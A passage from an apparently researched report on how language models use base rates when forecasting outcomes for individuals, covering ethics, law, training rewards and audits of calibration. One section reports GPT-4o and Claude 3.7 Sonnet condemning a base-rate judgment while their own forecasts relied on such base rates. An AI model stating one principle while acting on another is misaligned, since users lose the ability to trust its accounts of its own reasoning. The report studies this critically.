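Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, bases the right to be treated as an individual on autonomy, people's ability to shape their own lives. Respecting autonomy means giving reasonable weight to evidence of a person's own choices, and making predictions that leave room for the person to choose differently in future. An employer who rejects an applicant over an old conviction, despite clear evidence of rehabilitation, fails to do this. So does anyone who judges by race alone when better evidence is available. But on Eidelson's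 account, the right doesn't require ignoring true and relevant facts.

On this view, respecting someone can even require paying attention to their race. Eidelson cites an experiment in which university staff were more likely to answer white men who asked for mentoring. The same record of mentoring would show more initiative in a student from another group, so an admissions officer who ignored race would misjudge that student. In this report's terms, the mentoring record is a cue with a different likelihood ratio in different groups.

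Both versions rule out using a group average in place of evidence that the forecaster could easily have read, but they allow shrinkage. For example, an essay reflects an applicant's choices, yet giving it little weight is arguably reasonable if essays predict grades poorly.

People who want a stricter rule still have a good reply. Eidelson accepts that an act can be disrespectful because of what people take it to mean, and classifying people by race has a history that classifying them by degree subject does not. This is a reason to avoid racial base rates even when they are accurate, but it depends on social conventions, which can change. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals can explain only part of what is wrong with stereotyping.

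### Whether moral stakes change what the evidence supports

Some philosophers argue that using such a base rate can be a mistake about evidence as well as a moral wrong. On their view, called moral encroachment, how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on how morally bad it would be if the belief were false. A false belief based on someone's race can seriously wrong that person. Statistics strong enough to justify a belief about the weather may therefore be too weak to justify one about a stranger.

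In a standard example, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at a Washington club in 1995. A guest took Franklin, who was Black, for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Many people feel that she wronged him even if nearly every Black man in the building was an attendant. Rima Basu holds that a belief can itself wrong someone, whatever the believer does. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger objects to accepting a claim, which means treating it as settled, but not to thinking it probable.

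Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that the moral harm a belief may do matters to how we should act, but only evidence bears on whether the belief is true. They add that most racist beliefs already fail by ordinary standards of evidence, so no special standard is needed. Errors in either direction can also do harm. A parole board can keep someone locked up needlessly by overestimating their risk, or expose a victim to violence by underestimating it.

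A probability largely avoids the dispute, because a forecast of 33% does not treat anything about the person as settled. The stakes can then enter through the decision. If wrongly detaining someone has a cost *D* and wrongly releasing someone a cost *R*, a board that wants to minimise expected cost should detain only when the probability of reoffending is above

*D* ÷ (*D* + *R*)

If wrongful detention is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. Changing the costs changes the threshold and leaves the forecast alone.

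Sarah Moss's version of the view is harder to avoid because it also covers beliefs about probabilities. Moss argues that people forming an opinion about someone often have a moral duty to keep in mind that the person may be an exception to the statistics. A forecaster could reply that 33% already leaves room for exceptions, but Moss's point still applies to a manager who reads "33%" and from then on sees the person only as a bad risk.

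### Doubts about bare statistics

Courts are reluctant to find anyone liable on statistics alone. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's example, a cab injures someone at night, and the only evidence is that the Red Cab company runs six of the town's ten cabs. The probability that Red Cab is responsible is 60%, which appears to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not", yet a verdict against the company seems wrong. Thomson argues that this is because the evidence, unlike a witness's report, has no causal connection with the accident.

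David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher give a different explanation. The share of red cabs would be 60% whether or not a red cab was involved, so this evidence does not depend on what happened. Verdicts based on it would also weaken the incentive to drive carefully, because careful driving could not change them. Similarly, if parole depends mainly on the base rate for a prisoner's group, good behaviour in prison does little to improve the prisoner's chance of release.

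A forecast, unlike a verdict, is about an outcome that has not happened yet, so the outcome cannot have caused any of the evidence. If evidence had to be caused by the outcome, an interview score would be as merely statistical as a base rate. Thomson's side could answer that an interview may reflect the ability that will later produce good work, while the average for a person's sex reflects nothing in the person. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the interview a better predictor. A parole board that ignored base rates would still be relying on statistics, and those statistics would be worse.

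The doubts about fairness matter most when a forecast leads to something like punishment. They matter less when an employer must choose between two applicants, because one of them will be disappointed whatever the evidence.

### People condemn a judgment that they also make

Cao and colleagues tested whether people follow the egalitarian rule. They told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. If nurses perform some surgeries, the answer is the man, because more men than women are doctors. But 93% said the two were equally likely. The participants then rated a statement by "Person X", who had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The average rating was 2.28 on scales from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the statement was.

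In another experiment, people could share 30 cents with Person X. They gave 4 cents on average if Person X had favoured the man and 10 cents if Person X had called the two equally likely. How harshly people judged Person X depended on the job. When the question was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, at least a third of people agreed that the man was more likely to hold the job, and their ratings of Person X were close to neutral.

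People did use the base rate in their own probability estimates, but less than Bayes' rule implied. Cao and colleagues described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Before getting any further evidence, people gave the man a 69% chance of being the doctor, on average, and the woman 30%. One group then learned that the man had performed surgery and put his chance at 86%. Another group learned that the woman had performed surgery and put her chance at 78%. Bayes' rule, applied to each person's own estimates, gave averages of 88% and 72%, so the gap between the groups' answers was about half as large as the rule implied.

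In the last experiment, the same 348 people did both tasks. They judged a man who had talked to air traffic control more likely to be a pilot than a woman who had done the same (90% versus 68%). They then gave Person X an average rating of 3.29 for making the equivalent claim about doctors. Even those who gave the lowest possible ratings had judged the man more likely to be a pilot.

Cao and colleagues suggest another explanation for this apparent hypocrisy. Both a sexist and a statistician might say what Person X said, and people may think sexists are more common. If so, people would be using a base rate themselves when they judge Person X harshly.

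### The same test on language models

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* repeated these experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more than 5,000 trials. Both models condemned Person X more strongly than people did. The ratings in the table come from the experiment in which each respondent did both tasks, and the other rows come from separate experiments.

| Measure | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
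|---|---|---|---|
| Said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Median ratings of Person X (1 to 7) | 3 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cents given to Person X for favouring the man | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Cents given to Person X for saying "equally likely" | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Claude gave Person X the lowest possible score for fairness and justice in all 840 trials. Unlike people, the models also condemned Person X strongly when the job was butcher, firefighter or construction worker. Yet the models' own starting probabilities favoured men. GPT-4o's median probability that the man was the doctor was 73%, and Claude's was about 67%.

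The charge of hypocrisy over the surgery question is weaker than it first appears. In at least 99% of trials, the models' answers put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would be the doctor, and the man and the woman would be equally likely, so Person X would be wrong by the models' own figures. That could justify a low score for accuracy, but hardly the lowest score for fairness.

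The other jobs are a better test. Plenty of people who put out a fire are not firefighters, so the base rate still matters and Person X has a sound statistical case. The models still condemned Person X, but those trials did not elicit the models' own probabilities, so they do not show a model contradicting itself within one conversation. Both models are also well behind current ones.

A model's answer about whether it is fair to use group statistics is a poor guide to whether its forecasts use them. An employer who asks a model if it would be fair to consider sex may get a firm no, then get forecasts that depend on sex. The instruction "be accurate and fair" does not specify which averages the model may use, so the employer has to decide that, state it, and check whether the forecasts change when only the applicant's sex is changed.

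### Calibration by race

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a forecaster can be calibrated overall but not within groups. Suppose everyone in two equally large groups gets a forecast of 40%. If 30% of the first group and 50% of the second have the outcome, the forecasts are right on average but too high for the first group and too low for the second.

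Cruz and colleagues checked for this in their census test by comparing forecasts of high income for Black, white and Asian people. The two worst models gave Black people lower forecasts than Asian people with the same true chance of earning more than $50,000, by an average of 0.17 for the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B and 0.13 for the instruction-tuned Yi 34B. The other models showed no gaps as striking, and some base models erred in the opposite direction.

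The prompts stated each person's race, but correct use of racial base rates cannot explain these gaps, because it would give the same forecast to people with the same chance of the outcome. The two models must have exaggerated the effect of race or of facts correlated with it, so correcting this would make the models fairer and more accurate.

Calibration within each group does not satisfy every idea of fairness. Suppose a tool gives each prisoner either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending and is calibrated in two groups. If half of the first group and a quarter of the second get the 60% forecast, the groups' base rates are 40% and 30%. Among people who never reoffend, 33% of the first group and 14% of the second had the 60% forecast. A similar gap in false alarm rates between Black and white defendants started the public dispute over COMPAS. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool generally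 cannot be calibrated in both groups and also have equal error rates.

Warnings about uncertainty can also treat groups unequally. Sargeant and colleagues examine systems that withhold or flag predictions near 50%. If the outcome occurs in 50% of one group and 10% of another, a forecaster with no information about individuals beyond their group should predict 50% for everyone in the first and 10% for everyone in the second. The system would then flag everyone in the first group and no one in the second, although the forecaster has equally little information about the individuals in both.

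### The law

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. Other tools for predicting reoffending count as high-risk, as do those that screen job applicants, decide admissions or grade students. Their providers must check the data for bias, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

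American law sometimes forbids using an accurate base rate. In *Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. In 2023 the same court struck down Harvard's use of race in admissions, although colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain predictions risks unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010 if it leaves some groups to unaided human judgment more often than others. They consider it legally safer to show the prediction with a warning.

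In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to an individual sentence because the score relied on group data, and that the tool should not have considered his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score, but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It accepted the use of sex because this made the tool more accurate. It also required that judges be warned that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. This limitation applies to any forecast based on other people's outcomes, including one a judge makes without a tool.

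## Training and prompting models to shrink forecasts correctly

### Changing the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be rational. *Behavioral Economics of AI* tested a short instruction to think like a rational investor who follows expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Answers to questions about both beliefs and preferences became modestly more rational. Adding useful information to the instruction did not reduce the biases. Expected utility theory covers how to choose once the probabilities are known, so the instruction gave little guidance on estimating them.

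Wang and colleagues instead added a hint to the ReHeAT questions, reminding the models to use what they knew. Scores improved, which makes sense because the models knew the statistical principles but often failed to apply them to stories. Other common techniques helped less. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 31% to 35% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 35% to 31%. One worked example raised Llama 2's score from 27% to 42%, but this may be partly because Llama had trouble with the answer format without one. Further examples added little.

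Warning a model about bias can make its answers less accurate. Huang and colleagues found that such warnings made three models much less likely to favour the first option in a list, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgment questions, which include questions about base rates.

They also tried to reduce bias by changing models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They compared the activations produced by prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with those produced by prompts that discouraged it, then shifted the model's activations toward the second set. This cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. But when they targeted judgment biases in Qwen, its scores on tests of other abilities fell by up to 19 percentage points.

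The prompt for the judgment version is also a poor basis for teaching shrinkage. It was meant to discourage bias and included the claim that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance". A base rate summarizes such examples, so the prompt could worsen base-rate neglect even if it reduced other biases.

Another idea is to ask the model for several estimates at once. Doing so made extreme answers rarer in the earlier experiment with five weighted estimates, but those questions had no known correct probability. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) included questions with known correct probabilities, which gave the accuracy of a test and a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30%. If the test detects 90% of true cases and gives false alarms for 10% of the rest, the probability that a positive result is a true case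 is 8%, 50% or 79%, respectively.

Asking models for several estimates with weights, rather than the estimates alone, raised the average error on such problems by 2.75 percentage points. The increase came almost entirely from the models giving different estimates when asked for weights, since using the weights to average a given set of estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points. A short instruction to work through the arithmetic nearly eliminated the error, but that method needs a base rate and a likelihood ratio, which a CV doesn't contain.

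Switching to a newer model does not reliably help either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. On events after the models' training data ended, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Forecasting the base rate for every question would have scored only 0.024 to 0.033 worse. Newer versions and more expensive tiers of Claude were not significantly better.

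### Correcting the forecasts afterwards

An organisation with records of past forecasts and outcomes can leave the model alone and correct its numbers. The usual method is to fit an intercept and a slope by logistic regression:

corrected log odds = intercept + slope × stated log odds

Suppose a model forecasts reoffending for the 100 released prisoners in the earlier example, 20% of whom reoffend. The model ignores the base rate and also overreacts to the evidence by squaring each likelihood ratio. It treats the cue's ratio of 2 as 4. For people without the cue, the true ratio is 2/3 and the model treats it as 4/9. Starting from even odds, it arrives at these forecasts:

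| Group | Stated forecast | Stated log odds | Correct log odds | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | 80% | 1.39 | −0.69 | 33% |
| Without cue | 31% | −0.81 | −1.79 | 14% |

The stated log odds differ by 2.20 and the correct ones by 1.10, so the slope is 0.5. The intercept is −0.69 − 0.5 × 1.39 = −1.39, which is the logarithm of the prior odds, 1/4. The correction uses the slope to remove the overreaction and the intercept to restore the missing base rate. If the model gave another prisoner from this population a 90% chance, the corrected log odds would be −1.39 + 0.5 × 2.20 = −0.29, which corresponds to a probability of about 43%.

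Grether's equation shows when this correction will fail. If a model gives the cue a weight of *a* and the base rate a weight of *b*, rearranging the equation gives

slope = 1 ÷ *a*

intercept = (1 − *b* ÷ *a*) × log prior odds

The intercept therefore depends on the base rate in the population that supplied the records. In a prison system where half of those released reoffend, the right forecasts would be 67% and 40%, but the correction would still give 33% and 14%. The correction carries over to a new base rate only if *a* and *b* are equal, which makes the intercept zero. Otherwise the analyst has to recalculate the intercept. Here the new prior odds are even, so the new intercept is 0, which gives the right forecasts.

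The slope can also change with the kind of description. In Li and Rui's experiment, GPT-4 gave the base rate almost full weight with a neutral description and almost none with a stereotyped one. A single correction fitted to a mixture of the two would be wrong for both. An employer also can't fit the correction to applicants it rejected, because it has no outcomes for them, and a new prompt or model version may require a new fit. Even a perfect fit leaves the ranking of people unchanged, so it can't improve the AUC.

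In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) propose a correction for cases where outcomes are available to check a model's starting probabilities but not its updated ones. It corrects the starting probability, then multiplies the updated odds by the same factor by which the starting odds changed. Suppose a model gives a student a 40% chance of dropping out and raises this to 60% after reading an essay, but the true base rate is 20%. Correcting the starting odds from 2/3 to 1/4 multiplies them by 3/8. Multiplying the updated odds of 3/2 by 3/8 gives odds of 9/16, or a probability of 36%.

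This correction significantly reduced departures from Bayes' rule in tests on conversations, moral judgments and cultural norms. But it corrects only the prior. In the example, the model treated the essay as having a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and the corrected forecast uses the same ratio. If such essays are much weaker evidence than that, the corrected forecast of 36% is too high.

### Why a Brier reward teaches shrinkage

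Training can change the forecasts a model produces. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned high rewards. The choice of reward therefore determines whether training encourages the model to shrink its forecasts.

Let *p* be the true chance of an outcome given everything in the prompt, and let *q* be the model's forecast. The squared error is (1 − *q*)² if the outcome happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so the expected Brier score is

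*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecast does not affect the last term, so the expected score is lowest when *q* = *p*. A score with this property is called proper. For a prisoner with a 33% chance of reoffending, a forecast of 67% adds 0.11 to the expected score. If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, a model gets the highest expected reward by shrinking its forecasts by the right amount, even if nobody tells it the base rate or the likelihood ratio.

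Rewarding only right answers does not have this effect. For the same prisoner, "no" is right 67% of the time and "yes" 33% of the time, so the model learns to answer "no". It earns the same reward whether it puts the chance of reoffending at 1%, 33% or 49%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two. Their model gave an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer was right, and received

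reward = *C* − (*q* − *C*)²

where *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *c* of being right, the proof above gives an expected reward of

*c* − (*q* − *c*)² − *c*(1 − *c*) = *c*² − (*q* − *c*)²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals *c*, the probability that the answer is right. That maximum is *c*², so the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right. For the prisoner, answering "no" with 67% confidence gives an average reward of 0.44, compared with 0.11 for "yes" with 33% confidence.

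Some proper scores fail in this combination. If the Brier term is replaced by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an answer with an even chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it, which scores 0.

The proof covers the cases used in training. A model trained on a set in which half the people have the outcome learns to shrink toward 50%, which is far too high where the true rate is 5%. A Brier reward also encourages a model to use every predictive fact in the prompt, including race and sex. An employer who has decided not to use such facts has to keep them and their close substitutes out of the forecasts by other means.

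### What calibration rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where most answers require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense.

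| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: Brier score | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error | Other tests: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The same, with confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
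| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers scored as if it claimed 100% confidence every time. It was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions, its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUC was 0.50. The calibration reward fixed most of this overconfidence while hardly reducing accuracy.

Much of the gain came from learning the average success rate. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, close to the trained model's 0.21. The trained model's confidence also tended to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.69.

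Calibration transferred only partly to the other tests. The calibration error of 0.21 was less than half that of the model rewarded only for right answers, but it was still large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) argues that rewarding calibration gives a model the right incentive but doesn't guarantee good calibration, because limited data, imperfect training or a change in the kind of case can still spoil it.

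The second model, which learned to judge whether the first model's answers were right, did nearly as well on HotpotQA as the calibration reward. This is a more elaborate form of after-the-fact correction, and it requires running two large models. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for comparing the two approaches with the same data, model and computing budget.

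These questions also have fixed answers, so training taught the model to assess its own knowledge rather than to forecast what will happen to a stranger.

### How a proper reward can still produce extreme forecasts

A widely used training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) can undo the benefit of a proper score. It has the model answer the same question several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The problem comes from the next step, which divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

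Suppose a prisoner has a 20% chance of reoffending, and the model produces two forecasts, 10% and 25%. The 25% forecast is closer to the true probability. If the prisoner does not reoffend, the 10% forecast has the better Brier score, by about 0.05. If the prisoner does reoffend, the 25% forecast is better by about 0.25. The prisoner is four times as likely not to reoffend, but the difference in scores is nearly five times as large if he does, so the 25% forecast scores slightly better on average.

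With only two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The 10% forecast scores better four times out of five, and each of its rare but large losses counts no more than one of its frequent small gains. Repeated training therefore pushes the forecasts toward zero.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used simulated questions to demonstrate the problem. The questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers, and forecasts were graded with a logarithmic score, which is also proper. Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% in categories where fewer than half the answers were "yes" and to 99% in the others. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the forecasts closely matched the true rates.

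They found the same thing when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real experiments on genes. Calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Accuracy hardly differed (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Bereket and Leskovec balanced the gene data so that half the experiments had the outcome. Even the well-calibrated version would therefore need a new intercept in settings where strong effects are rare. If only 5% of experiments had the outcome, its forecast of 50% should become 5%.

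### Training on real events

Prediction markets supply thousands of questions whose outcomes are uncertain but soon known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used a Brier reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 automatically generated ones. Each prompt included news headlines from before the forecast date. The model saw each question only once, because repetition would have let it memorise the outcomes. The researchers then tested it on 1,265 later questions.

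| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The training helped, but the market's forecasts were still much better. Turtel and colleagues also ran into the problem with GRPO. With the standard version and no extra safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, though some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

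A forecaster that searches for its own evidence can miss useful information or draw the wrong probability from what it finds. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that, under a proper score, the losses from these two errors add up to the forecaster's expected loss beyond that of an ideal forecaster who uses all the information available on the forecast date. Even the ideal forecaster has some expected loss, because the outcome is still uncertain. Shrinkage concerns the second error, drawing the wrong probability from the evidence. That is the only error that matters when a model must judge an applicant from a fixed file.

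Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search news articles and forecast 1,028 events at several dates before each was settled. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, so they scored each forecast by adding up the squared errors for all the outcomes, which gives a score from 0 to 2. Training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626 on later events from the same source, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on a separate benchmark, FutureX. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771 and 0.680, only slightly worse than the model before training.

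A test in which the trained and untrained versions forecast from each other's evidence showed that both searching and forecasting had improved. The success on FutureX is evidence that the gains transfer, but only to other public events. None of these experiments used a proper scoring rule to train a model on outcomes for applicants, students or prisoners, and there is usually much more written evidence about events in the news than about a stranger's future.

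### Training on a Bayesian model's answers

A model can also learn by copying a calculator that follows Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, sees which one the user preferred, and repeats this with new flights. After five rounds, the assistant should have a fair idea of how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

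The researchers trained one version of each of three small models to copy an assistant that always knew the user's choice, and another to copy a Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds because it had little evidence. The table gives accuracy with no extra training, after training on correct answers, and after training on the Bayesian assistant's answers, in that order. Random guessing would score 33% on flights and hotels.

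| Model | Flights (training task) | Hotels (new task) | Web shopping (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% / 61% / 76% | 37% / 53% / 66% | 54% / 61% / 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% / 62% / 75% | 41% / 56% / 65% | 59% / 63% / 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% / 53% / 68% | 36% / 48% / 59% | 43% / 66% / 69% |

The Bayesian assistant itself reached 81% on flights. In every case, training a model on the assistant's educated guesses worked better than training it on the correct answers, probably because the guesses depend only on evidence that is also available to the model. After one round, the correct answer depends partly on luck, so it is a noisier training signal.

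The transfer to web shopping is impressive because the products were real and the researchers could not easily write down a Bayesian solution. But the experiment taught updating more than the use of base rates, because the Bayesian assistant treated all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally common and so had no informative base rate to use.

When 500 real people replaced the simulated users, the untrained models did well from the start but did not improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people's preferences are predictable, since most like cheap flights, and that the models had already learned these base rates. The versions trained on Bayesian answers improved with more evidence, but they outperformed the untrained models in only some model families.

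*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what the training had changed. The Gemma model trained on Bayesian answers made the same choice as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. Reordering the evidence made no significant difference to either model. The researchers could also estimate the user's preferences from activations in the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the Bayesian-trained one. Transferring those estimates into the model trained on correct answers made its choices more Bayesian, though not as good as those of the Bayesian-trained model.

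The trained model's probabilities were still too extreme: it put more probability on its preferred flight than the Bayesian assistant did. This is unsurprising because its training data included the assistant's choices but not the probabilities behind them. A developer could teach shrinkage directly by training a model on the probabilities themselves, such as 33% for the prisoner with the cue.

Atwell and colleagues tried a version of this that needs no outcomes. They asked a model for its starting probability and for how likely the evidence would be if the predicted event did or did not happen, calculated the forecast that Bayes' rule implied, and trained the model to give that forecast. This significantly reduced departures from Bayes' rule. It also reduced the models' tendency to move toward an opinion more when the user held it than when someone else did, which matters if a manager mentions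 liking an applicant before asking for a forecast. But a model trained this way can still give wrong forecasts that are perfectly consistent with Bayes' rule, because the method takes the model's starting probability and evidence likelihoods as given.

### Training that adds variety without insight

Training on people's actual answers can make individual predictions worse. Ahn and colleagues compared two digital-twin models that had been fine-tuned, or given extra training, on survey data with the original models. In the 19 twin studies, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human level. But it explained less of the variation in answers that came from people's lasting, question-specific views, falling from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the total variation. In Twin-2K-500, the same measure fell from 5.67 to 0.52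 points for GPT-4.1 mini. Neither fine-tuned model matched the average answers more closely than the original did.

This does not contradict the proof about the Brier score, because a single predicted answer is not a probability. A model trained on real answers can learn how often each answer occurs among similar people and then pick one at random in those proportions, which is a poor guess about any particular person. Ahn and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause. If it was, averaging many predictions for the same person would help.

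A larger experiment on life histories had better results, but it did not measure calibration. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on the records of about 65,000 people in a German household survey. Given part of a person's history, the model correctly predicted the type of the next recorded event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis, 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a conventional algorithm. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost.

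Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model useful regularities about people's lives. But these scores are based only on the model's best guess, so they can't show whether its probabilities were too extreme.

### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks for "calibrated uncertainty" and tells the models not to convey more or less confidence than they have. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI also asks them to express uncertainty. The spec's first version, from 2024, ranked confident right answers highest and confident wrong answers lowest, with hedged answers in between.

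These passages are about confidence in general and do not mention base rates or forecasts about individuals. OpenAI's ranking is hard to apply to such forecasts, because a forecast of a 33% chance of reoffending is neither a right nor a wrong answer about one prisoner. If a grader counted it as a hedged "no", a flat "no" would rank higher for the two in three prisoners who do not reoffend.

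## How to check whether a model shrinks enough

An employer, court or laboratory can audit a model by running it on past cases with known outcomes. The auditor should first specify the group, the outcome, the time period, the model version and the exact prompt. The cases should be a random sample of the kind the model will be used on, with their natural base rate rather than an artificial 50%. The model's training text must not include information about the outcomes.

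### A worked audit

Suppose a parole board has the files of 1,000 people it released, 100 of whom were convicted of a violent offence within two years. The board removes the names, gives each file to a model and asks for the probability of such a conviction. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model gives only four different answers.

| Model's forecast | People | Reconvicted | Share reconvicted |
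|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 680 | 40 | 6% |
| 20% | 135 | 15 | 11% |
| 50% | 125 | 25 | 20% |
| 80% | 60 | 20 | 33% |

The model is right about the people to whom it gives 6%, but it overreacts to the more alarming files. Its forecasts average 17.8%, nearly twice the base rate. A logistic regression of outcomes on forecasts gives

corrected log odds = −1.39 + 0.5 × stated log odds

The calibration slope is therefore 0.5, and the correction turns the four forecasts into 6%, 11%, 20% and 33%.

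The model's Brier score is 0.110, which is worse than the 0.090 the board would get by forecasting 10% for everyone without using the files. The model's forecasts still contain useful information from the files, because correcting them improves their score to 0.084. Reassigning the original forecasts to people at random would also worsen their expected score from 0.110 to 0.142.

Researchers often leave out the comparison with the base rate. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none reported how well the average answer would have predicted them. A board should take the base rate from earlier cases, since it wouldn't know the current group's rate in advance, but a small error in that rate barely changes the score. Forecasting 12% for everyone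 in this example would score 0.0904.

The board should repeat the check within groups. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people are women, and the corrected forecasts imply 20 reconvictions among them when there were only 10. Chance would typically shift that count by about four, so the forecasts are probably too high for women. If so, they must be too low for men, because the totals match. The check is much less informative for small groups. If the forecasts implied three reconvictions in a group of 30, a count of one or six would be only weak evidence that they were wrong.

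*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes another check for models that both give a probability and recommend an action. If the probability reflects all the model's information about the outcome, the recommendation should add nothing to it. Suppose the model recommended against releasing 45 of the 135 people it gave a 20% chance of reconviction, and 10 of the 15 reconvictions were among those 45. The reconviction rate would then be 22% for them and 6% for the other 90, so the recommendation would contain information that the probability left out.

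### How many cases the slope needs

In the worked audit, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.37 to 0.63, so 1,000 cases are more than enough to detect an error of this size. Confirming that the correction worked takes more cases, and they must be new, because the corrected slope automatically equals 1 on the original ones. With 1,000 new cases, the interval would still run from about 0.73 to 1.27 even if the correction were perfect. To narrow it to a width of 0.3, the board would need about 3,200 new cases, including about 320 with the outcome.

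The difference arises because the corrected forecasts vary less, which makes their slope harder to estimate. It is therefore easier to detect that a model makes extreme forecasts than to confirm that it shrinks them properly.

A common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without to estimate the slope, and 200 of each for a full calibration curve. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models*, even 200 of each can give imprecise estimates, especially of calibration. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, explain that such rules don't account for how widely the forecasts vary. Their example is a model that predicts which patients admitted to hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% did. Estimating the slope with a confidence interval 0.3 wide required 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorated,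 and an interval 0.2 wide required 2,137. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give simpler formulas that assume the forecasts follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale.

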